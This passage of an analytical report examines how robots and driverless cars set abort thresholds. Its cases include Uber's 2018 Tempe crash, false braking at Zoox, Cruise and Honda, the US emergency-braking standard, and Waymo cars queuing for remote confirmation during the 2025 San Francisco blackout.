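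People also had to spend a lot of time answering questions. In the toy-food test, KnowNo asked for help in 92 of every 100 trials and completed about 36 more tasks, which is roughly 2.6 trials with an interruption for each extra success. KnowNo asks for help more often when it uses a worse language model. With GPT-3.5, an older model, it still chose the right plan as often as required in the kitchen scenarios, but it needed help in 86% of them instead of 67%.

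More recent work tries to reduce the number of questions without lowering the target. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) retrains the language model with a penalty for wrong options that pass the cut-off. The penalty applies mainly when the correct option passes too, so training first gets the correct option past the cut-off and then removes the wrong ones. The paper reports fewer requests for help than with other ways of retraining. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) identifies overconfidence as a cause of unnecessary questions. If a model is often sure of wrong answers, calibration has to set a very lenient cut-off, which lets in many useless options. The paper's method reduced the number of questions by adjusting the model's probabilities before calibration so that "none of these" gets a meaningful share.

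*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by whether the robot completes the whole task, because an uncertain movement may be harmless or may ruin a later step. Task completion is closer to what the user cares about than the accuracy of each decision.

KnowNo's guarantee, like that of the failure detectors, applies only to situations resembling the calibration data. In tests on real robots, CoFineLLM remained robust when the tasks and surroundings differed from those used for training and calibration, which is encouraging but not guaranteed. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. And someone has to be free to answer, which was a problem when many Waymo cars asked for help at once during the San Francisco blackout.

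### Keeping a safe distance from people

A robot arm can hurt a person while doing its task perfectly. Speed-and-separation monitoring deals with this danger by measuring the distance to the nearest person and stopping the arm when the distance gets too short. The threshold has to leave enough room for the arm to stop before the two can touch:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *m*.

Here *v*ₕ is the person's walking speed and *v*ᵣ is the arm's speed towards the person. The system takes *t*ᵣ seconds to react, and the arm takes *t*ₛ seconds to brake, moving a distance *b* as it does. The margin *m* allows for sensor errors and an outstretched hand.

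Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking. With a margin of 0.20 m, the arm has to begin its stop when the person is 1.09 m away. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the distance falls to 0.69 m. An arm that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working when a faster one would have to stop.

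Standards for industrial robots set requirements for this kind of protection, but they don't measure how much work a factory loses because of it. ISO, the international standards body, revised the main standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*.

Adding half a metre to the 1.09 m threshold increases the area in which a person stops the arm from 3.7 to 7.9 square metres. If people spread out evenly around the robot, an arm that used to stand still for 5% of the day would stand still for about 11%. The actual increase in stopped time depends on where people walk and how long the arm takes to restart, so a factory would have to measure it.

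### Why a balancing robot cannot simply cut its power

Cutting the power to a bolted-down arm is usually a good fallback, because brakes can hold its joints in place. But a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts their power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

If a 1.7 m robot falls like a rigid rod pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at √(3*gL*), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the robot's height. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A person who needs a second to notice and react has almost no time left to move away. A real robot's knees and hips would bend, which could slow the fall or change its direction.

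The harm an abort does therefore depends on who is nearby. Suppose a fall would hit someone half the time, and being hit is as bad as the accident the stop is meant to prevent. Then *A* is at least half of *H*, and cutting the power makes sense only if the chance of that accident is above 50%. If nobody is within reach, *A* is mostly the cost of repairing the robot, and it is reasonable to stop at a much lower chance of an accident.

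A better fallback would stop the arms at once but keep the legs powered while the robot crouches or sits down. This stop is slower and relies on the balance controller, which may be what failed. If so, the robot may fall whichever fallback the designer chose, and the only remaining protection is to keep people at a distance.

In proposing a new standard, ISO explained that existing ones did not cover robots that balance actively. Its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and ISO 10218 covers robot arms but not the risks of moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will set safety requirements for balancing robots in industrial settings, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under review, so its requirements could still change.

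Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version, begun in January 2026, that excludes some dangerous uses, such as carrying molten metal.

*A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by the Humanoid Study Group of the engineering association IEEE, has a chapter on stability. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, describes the study as a roadmap rather than a standard and notes that it calls for new ways to test stability and how robots fall. Such tests would have to come before any sensible limit on falls, because a buyer cannot compare two robots' emergency stops unless both have gone through the same test.

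Until there is a standard, companies can keep people away from humanoids. The Robot Report described a humanoid called Digit working for the logistics company GXO with no people nearby, much as a conventional industrial robot would. It also pointed out that, without an approved standard, every customer has to do its own risk assessment. Keeping people away makes it far less dangerous to cut the robot's power, but the robot then can't work alongside them.

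## Emergency braking suppressed at Uber and unneeded at Zoox

Unlike a humanoid in a factory, a driverless car has to share its space with the public. If it brakes too late, it may hit someone in front, and if it brakes for no reason, someone may run into it from behind. In March 2018, an Uber test car failed to brake in time and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after engineers had restricted its emergency braking to avoid false alarms. In April 2024, two cars from the robotaxi company Zoox braked hard without needing to, and motorcyclists ran into them.

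### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo XC90 approached at about 44 mph under the control of Uber's software, with one operator in the driver's seat. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2018), relied on a preliminary report that put the first detection about 6 seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency 1.3 seconds before. The final report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), corrects these times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

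The car detected her with radar and with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The table follows the final report's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
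| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

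The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no data showing that she was moving. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for such crossings. The operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

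For more than four seconds, the car tracked a person walking towards its lane without predicting any conflict. A stricter abort threshold would have made little difference during that time, because the estimate of danger was wrong. The emergency braking settings mattered only in the last 1.2 seconds.

### How action suppression worked

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). When the software detected an emergency, it held back any braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

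After the pause, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Taken literally, these rules left little room for automatic hard braking in a real emergency, because the same limits defined an emergency and capped the car's response. If the car could not avoid a collision within those limits when the one-second pause began, it could do so later only if the obstacle moved, the prediction changed or the car found another way past. At 43 mph, the car travelled about 19 m during the pause.

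The pause had a fixed length, so it delayed the response to a clear detection as much as to a doubtful one. In this case the evidence was confusing, and a cautious engineer might have wanted a moment to check it. The NTSB accepts that a short suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objects to combining it with a rule that the car must not brake just to make a crash less severe.

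The cost rule supports that objection, because when a collision is nearly certain, even a partly effective fallback is worth using unless the stop itself would be almost as harmful. Uber's rule treated a partly effective fallback as useless and withheld hard braking when the software rated the danger highest.

### How much the pause mattered

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was a little over 20 m from Herzberg and moving at 43 mph. As a rough estimate from the timeline, immediate braking at 0.71 g would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph.

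Removing the pause alone would have helped much less. Under the old jerk limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g of braking, longer than the time left, so it would still have hit her at roughly 34 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the car would have reached 0.71 g in 0.35 seconds and hit her at about 24 mph. The jerk limit, which was intended to keep the braking smooth, therefore mattered at least as much as the pause.

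These estimates assume that Herzberg stayed in the car's path, but slowing the car also gives a pedestrian time to walk clear. Volvo simulated the XC90's standard emergency braking with 20 variations of her movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The simulated car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady speed, so it probably overstates how well the system works. But tests on a real car support its result. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

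Uber's car could not use this protection because Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber therefore replaced a working emergency brake with one that did less in some respects.

### The operator as backup

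Uber relied on the operator to act when the software did not. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. According to records, her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it.

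The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision among the contributing factors.

In practice, the operator was a backup only if she noticed the danger without the software's help. The software sounded no alert when the pause began, and it alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Even an alert at the start of the pause would have given her only 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and act.

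Human operators also tend to become a worse backup as the software improves, because people who monitor a machine that rarely fails pay less attention to it. Researchers call this automation complacency. Uber had cameras that recorded its operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

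By suppressing braking, Uber in effect assumed that a person would step in whenever the car failed to abort. If that person is looking away a third of the time, the assumption fails in at least a third of emergencies, and probably more, because someone who has just looked up still needs time to react. Before choosing the setting, Uber could have used its own recordings to measure how often people looked away.

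### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed several parts of the system:

- The software no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked even if it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
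- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Each car again carried two operators, and a camera alerted them and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber tested shorter pauses before eliminating the pause, and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. That suggests the new system did not need the pause, but it does not show that the old system could have done without it. The new software made better predictions, and at 25 mph a car braking at 0.71 g needs about 9 m to stop, compared with 29 m at 45 mph. A slower car can therefore wait longer for good evidence before it has to brake.

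When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, the car correctly identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking with more than 4 seconds left, and avoided the crash. If the simulation is right, better prediction would have prevented the emergency, and the emergency braking setting would hardly have mattered.

Neither test shows how many false alarms the original pause prevented. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every trip covered the whole 11.2-mile loop. The company could have recorded every detected emergency on those trips and checked how many were real, but the final report gives no such count.

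It does list 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars under computer control between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Engineers who saw this record had reason to worry about sudden braking, but it does not show how many of the 25 followed a hard stop, and cars waiting at traffic lights also get hit from behind.

### Braking for harmless riders at Zoox

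On April 24, 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist ran into the back of the car while accelerating, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from its left side to its right. The car braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit it. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), the NHTSA notice that opened an investigation on May 10, says that both riders had minor injuries. Each car was a Toyota Highlander with Zoox's software and a safety driver.

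NHTSA closed the investigation on March 31, 2025, after a recall of 258 vehicles. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports that the agency examined Zoox's records of hard braking and found that the company's cars had contributed to four collisions. Three people were injured, and all four collisions involved a vulnerable road user, NHTSA's term for a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

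According to Claims Journal (2025), the first of the two faults described in the recall could occur when the car's traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The software could react too cautiously and brake unnecessarily hard. A false abort is particularly bad at a green light because drivers behind expect the car to move off and may already be accelerating.

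The second fault could occur when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached quickly from behind. The software could wrongly predict a collision and brake, which made a real collision more likely. Suppose a motorcycle is 15 m behind a car and closing at 5 m/s. If neither vehicle changes speed, the rider has 3 seconds to steer around the car. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the rider has about 1.6 seconds.

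Braking cannot prevent a collision with someone who is about to hit the car from behind. Under the cost rule, the fallback fails every time in that case, so no level of danger justifies it. Braking might help if the rider were about to cut in front, and the rider in San Francisco was moving sideways across the lane. The published documents do not specify what kind of collision the software predicted. In either case, whether the car should brake depends on where the danger is, and a single threshold for the probability of a collision does not include that information.

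Zoox imposed interim restrictions within a day of each crash. It sent updated software to the test cars in July 2024 and to its driverless robotaxis in November. The company told the regulator that neither fault had recurred after April 28 and that neither had ever occurred on the driverless cars. It argued that neither was a safety defect, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences mild, but it agreed to a voluntary recall.

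Checking the claim that the situations were unlikely requires a rate, but neither Zoox's account nor the regulator's closing document gives the miles driven or the number of hard-braking events. They also give no figures on whether the updated software now brakes too late for cyclists who do ride into the car's path. The update may have corrected the bad predictions, or it may only have made the cars less cautious near crosswalks. Outside observers could not tell which until a car failed to brake when it needed to.

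### Cruise's 7,632 hard stops

The investigation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, came closer to measuring how often hard braking leads to a crash. It ran from December 2022 to August 2024, covered 1,194 vehicles, and was separate from the inquiries into the 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the closing document, counts 7,632 times that Cruise's software braked hard. The cars contributed to 10 reported crashes, about one for every 763 times the software braked hard. Four of those crashes injured a vulnerable road user.

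This figure is not the rate at which false aborts cause crashes, because the regulator selected the events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. Some of the stops may have saved a pedestrian's life. Assuming all 10 crashes followed unneeded braking, the rate would be 10 in 763, or 1.3%, if a tenth of the hard stops were unneeded, and 13% if only one in a hundred was. The break-even point in the earlier example, 4.8%, lies between these two rates.

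The 0.13% is still useful as a rough estimate of the risk of any hard stop, which is part of *A* in the cost rule. But unneeded stops may well be more dangerous than justified ones, because drivers behind may see a real hazard, such as a child running into the road, but can't see one that exists only in the software.

Cruise attributed the unexpected braking to three possible causes. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could become less precise when another vehicle was very near, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead. Two of the three involve close followers, who have the least time to respond. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Cruise did not think a recall was necessary but accepted one to end the investigation. The company showed the regulator data in which updated software braked hard less often.

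The same investigation examined cars that had stopped and become stuck. None of these incidents led to a crash or an injury. The regulator concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and whether its hazard lights make it visible. A stuck car can also block traffic or an ambulance, and counts of crashes and injuries leave out that harm.

### Why a count of crashes is not a rate

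To set an abort threshold, an engineer needs to know how much harm a typical false abort does. The simplest measure is the share of false aborts that cause a crash. The four Zoox collisions give the number of crashes, if all four stops were unneeded, but not the number of false aborts. If the cars had stopped needlessly 40 times, one false abort in 10 would have led to a collision, and the fleet would urgently need a less strict threshold. If they had done so 40,000 times, the rate would have been one in 10,000, and it might be right to leave the threshold alone.

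Dividing crashes by miles driven instead measures how much danger the cars bring to the roads they use. Suppose one car brakes needlessly every 100 miles, and one such stop in 1,000 causes a crash. Another brakes needlessly every 10,000 miles, but one such stop in 10 causes a crash. Both average one crash per 100,000 miles, so telling them apart requires a count of braking events. The first car's engineers should try to reduce false aborts, and the second car's should probably make the braking gentler.

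The next table shows that dividing by the number of vehicles is even worse. It compares the robotaxis with the Honda CR-V and Accord, which the regulator has investigated since February 2022.

| Fleet | Vehicles | Crashes linked to braking | Crashes per 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 258 | 4 | 15.5 |
| Cruise | 1,194 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 47 | 0.016 |

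Per vehicle, Zoox's figure is nearly a thousand times Honda's, but the two figures are not a direct comparison of how often the software brakes needlessly. A robotaxi may drive all day in a crowded city, while many private cars are parked most of the day. US rules also require companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars, whereas the Honda figures come mostly from the manufacturer and from people who chose to complain. Even the required reports left out one of the four Zoox collisions, because it did not meet the conditions for reporting.

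The counts in the Honda investigation also depend on when and how they were made. When the investigation opened, NHTSA listed 278 complaints and 6 crashes among an estimated 1.7 million vehicles. By April 2024 the investigation had grown to include later models, and NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints, 31 alleging a crash and 50 an injury. The higher totals of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents also include Honda's records. The increase does not show that the brakes were getting worse, because more vehicles, more time and more publicity could all have contributed to it.

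Honda and its customers also disagreed about what counts as a false abort. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system and its limits. Many customers said that dealers either could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal. A driver who has already seen the car ahead turning off the road may find the braking pointless, while an engineer reviewing a recording of the event may find it reasonable.

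Robotaxi companies could settle much of this, because their cars record what the sensors detected. Reviewers could take a random sample of 400 from Cruise's 7,632 hard stops and judge whether each was needed, without knowing whether a crash followed. They could then estimate the share of unneeded stops to within about 5 percentage points. Combined with the crash reports, that share would give a usable estimate of the harm per false abort. If unneeded stops were very rare, the reviewers would need a larger sample.

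### What the US braking rule tests

The US standard for emergency braking in new cars covers both failures to brake and false aborts, but its requirements for failures to brake are much more extensive. The car has to avoid touching a stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead in tests at a range of speeds, and it has to avoid a dummy pedestrian in daylight and darkness. NHTSA specifies only two tests for false aborts. The car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over holes, which can cause radar errors, and it drives between two parked cars.

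Under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published online by eCFR, the car fails if its automatic braking exceeds what the driver's own braking would produce by 0.25 g or more. A car may therefore brake slightly for the plate and still pass. At just under 0.25 g, it loses about 5 mph each second. A loss of 10 mph over three seconds, which is within the range Tesla drivers reported, averages only 0.15 g.

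The test conditions also leave out many situations in which a car might brake by mistake. The road must be dry and uniform, without large cracks. Testers may not drive towards a low sun, in rain or fog, or under a bridge or an overhead sign. No objects other than those the test requires may stand within 7.4 m of the car's path. These conditions make the tests repeatable, but passing the tests is weak evidence about false aborts over thousands of miles of ordinary driving. A manufacturer that designed only for the tests would have strong reason to choose a strict threshold.

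The standard also bars manufacturers from providing a control that turns the system off, with exceptions such as towing and police vehicles. The designers of the F-16's collision avoidance system had to limit nuisance activations partly because pilots could switch it off. Car drivers will rarely have that option, so pressure on manufacturers to limit false aborts will depend more on complaints and defect investigations.

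None of these requirements is in force yet. Large manufacturers must comply from September 1, 2029, but on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying this to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers would get another year. NHTSA found in preliminary tests of 2025 models that current systems cannot consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light.

### Weighing false braking against its benefits

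The law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* cites the regulator's 2024 forecast that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. This is not a measured reduction in crashes. The regulator's head has also said that existing systems prevent "countless crashes", but that statement gives no figure.

Honda's 93 reported injury incidents among 3 million vehicles amount to 31 per million. At that rate, if about 15 million new cars and light trucks joined the road each year, each year's vehicles would produce about 465 such incidents. By this rough comparison, injuries from false braking would have to be about 50 times as common as reported to cancel out the forecast benefit.

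The comparison has weaknesses. The Hondas had been on the road for only part of their lives, drivers do not report every injury, and nobody has confirmed that false braking caused all 93. The forecast estimates the extra benefit of a stricter standard, whereas the Honda reports concern systems already on the road. A system built to meet that standard might also produce more false aborts than Honda's. Even so, the difference is fifty-fold, so emergency braking in ordinary cars probably prevents many more injuries than it causes.

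The forecast for consumer cars cannot show that a robotaxi's threshold is well chosen. Emergency braking in a consumer car acts only when the software predicts an imminent collision, and a human does the rest of the driving. Zoox's and Cruise's software controls the brakes all the time, so it has many more chances to brake needlessly and no attentive driver to compensate when it fails to brake.

The proposed delay to the standard would also mean more missed aborts. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and says it puts all road users at greater risk. If the regulator's forecast is right and the delay postpones the full benefit by two years, it would lead to about 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries. The true numbers are probably lower, because almost all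 new cars already have some form of automatic braking and manufacturers may improve it before they have to.

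## Waymo's cars waiting for human confirmation in the San Francisco blackout

A driverless car can abort by braking hard in an emergency, or by standing still until a person tells it to go on. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used the second method at some junctions where its software had low confidence. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars then sent confirmation requests faster than its staff could answer them, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited.

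### What the cars did on December 20

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account of the day of the blackout in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in driverless cars. A Waymo car treats an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, it first requests confirmation from Remote Assistance, staff who respond to the car's requests from a distance but don't drive it. The car waits for a response, which usually comes promptly. The abort threshold is the level of uncertainty at which the car requests confirmation, and the fallback is waiting.

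Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but Waymo reports no notable trouble with them in the first few hours. At about 3 PM, it began returning cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and hurried to park the cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

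Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest.

### What the 1,593 stops measure

The commission defines a stoppage as any stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that not all the stops were related to dark signals. Some may have resulted from congestion, erratic drivers or an ordinary wait behind another stationary vehicle. It also argues that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received.

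The figure counts stops rather than cars, and each car stopped about twice on average. In its description of a public hearing on March 2, 2026, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mistook the stops for cars and wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been at most 23 long stops per 100 crossings. The true figure is lower, but Waymo has not released the data needed to calculate it.

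No one outside the company can calculate the rate of false aborts, because that would require knowing how many times a car asked for confirmation and in what share of those cases it could safely have crossed without asking. Nearly all the cars later drove on, so many of the waits were probably unnecessary, although some junctions may have become safer to cross by the time the answer came.

The 96% figure also doesn't reflect how long the cars stood still, because a 2-minute stop and a 50-minute stop count equally. The 1,593 stops totaled at least 53 hours. If they averaged 10 minutes, the total was about 265 hours.

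### The city's account

San Francisco's transport agency replied two weeks later on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases in which a Waymo car hindered the fire department:

- At 2:20 PM, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that more units could get through.
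- At 5:14 PM, dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car then blocked on its way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 PM, firefighters set out for another fire. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked an additional one. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

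The agency found seven incidents in which Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport, one of which delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. It gives no example of a car delaying the police.

| | Waymo | SFMTA |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | About 5 PM | First blocked fire crew at 2:20 PM |
| Number of events | 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds | 42 reported incidents, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday |
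| Cars moved by first responders | 2 that Waymo knows of | At least 4 |
| Effect on emergency services | Declines to speculate | One ambulance delayed, two fire responses hindered |
| Need for new rules | None arising from this event | Mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet |

Both starting times may be right, since Waymo was describing how its cars handled dark signals, and the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason, such as the fire engines around it. But the case shows that Waymo's cars were already getting in the way well before the backlog that the company blames for the congestion.

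The city received the most reports from 6 to 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service. The cars still had to reach a parking place or a depot, probably past more dark signals. Some people may also have reported a car only after it had blocked their street for a long time.

Waymo's count of 1,593 stops includes stops that bothered nobody, while SFMTA's 42 incidents include only cars that someone reported at a specific location. SFMTA considers its count far too low, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also acknowledges that the harm from the stranded cars is hard to separate from the harm caused by the outage itself. Its reports are therefore strong evidence of individual delays but weak evidence of the total delay.

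The two sides agree more closely on retrievals. SFMTA inferred from Waymo's percentage that people had to retrieve up to 64 cars, and SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals. Waymo notes that the total includes cars that had already parked out of the way of traffic.

### The emergency line was overloaded too

Waymo has a telephone line on which police, firefighters and dispatchers can ask it to move a car. Between about 3 and 8 PM, the city's emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatch centre handled 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

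At the hearing, Waymo apologised and explained that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the emergency line. The help meant to limit the harm from a stopped car was therefore least available when the most cars had stopped. An engineer who estimates *A*, the cost of an abort, from ordinary days would miss this, because emergency calls are not delayed on those days.

This had happened before on a smaller scale. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the line five times on June 8, 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

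### How a safe setting for one car can fail for a fleet

If 800 cars each met one dark signal a day at random times and asked for confirmation every time, staff would receive a request about every two minutes. A small team could answer each one in seconds. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars meet dark signals at the same time, so their requests arrive together.

Waymo has not published the number of requests or the number of staff, so the figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive. The backlog grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait 10 minutes for an answer, even though staff take no longer to answer each request than before. If only 55 requests arrived each minute, the average wait would be seconds.

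The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute after those 20 minutes, clearing the backlog takes another 20 minutes. This may be one reason the city's reports peaked after 6 PM.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect. A car that is already waiting sends no new requests, so the surge slows down as more of the fleet gets stuck. If 829 cars each drive for 10 minutes between one answer and the next request, and staff can answer 60 requests a minute, the queue levels off at about 229 cars, each waiting just under 4 minutes. With half as many staff, it levels off at about 529 cars, each waiting nearly 18 minutes, more than four times as long.

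Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some of the stranded robotaxis also blocked others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may release a car that still cannot move because the one in front is waiting for an answer. Smith suspects that companies manage their queues badly, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He was partly speculating, but Waymo has since introduced a system for prioritizing the problems its staff handle.

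A single abort causes more delay when there is a queue. In the hypothetical surge, each request takes up one second of the staff's capacity, so a needless request at the start makes each of the 1,800 requests in the next 20 minutes wait one second longer. This adds 30 minutes of waiting in total. On a quiet day, the same request might hold up one car for 10 seconds. The delay is 180 times longer in the surge, so under the cost rule the threshold should be 180 times higher. If a 0.01% chance of an accident justified asking on the quiet day, the car should ask during the surge only when the chance is above 1.8%.

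That calculation assumes that a car can only ask or cross, and that delay is the only drawback of asking. Waiting in the path of an ambulance is worse than waiting at an empty junction, which would raise the threshold for asking further. But a junction without lights may be more dangerous in heavy traffic, so more cars would have enough doubt to exceed even the higher threshold. Still, no fixed threshold can be right both on a quiet day and during a surge.

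Designers could also limit how long a car waits for an answer, after which it would either cross slowly by itself or move to the side of the road. Waymo describes no such limit. KnowNo also relies on someone being free to answer, but a kitchen robot that gets no answer merely stands idle.

Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. He has argued for several years that the engineering standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that simply stops in a lane where a human driver would not is arguably not highly automated, because it still depends on a person. How the stop is classified determines whether the company can describe it as a safe outcome.

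### Where the setting came from and how Waymo changed it

In its blog post, Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". It says they had worked in smaller outages and that it was now adjusting them to its current fleet size. The company has not described any calculation behind the original setting. It hardly needed one when it had few cars and plenty of staff, because an unnecessary request did little harm. As the fleet grew, the rule stayed in place and a surge of requests could do more harm.

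Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. By the end of January 2026, it had a system for marking blacked-out regions for the cars, which it expected to reduce confirmation requests. It had also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also given its emergency line staff more training.

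Information about the outage makes a car request confirmation less often, even if its threshold stays the same. A signal that appears dark to a camera may have lost power, or glare or a passing lorry may be hiding its light. On an ordinary day, the second explanation is a serious possibility, and a car that relied on the image might drive through a red light. Once the car has information that the whole district has no power, the first explanation becomes far more likely, and the car's estimate of danger falls.

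The information could mislead a car if some signals inside the marked region still work or come back on early. How much this matters depends on how precisely Waymo draws the region and how fast it updates the boundary, neither of which Waymo has published.

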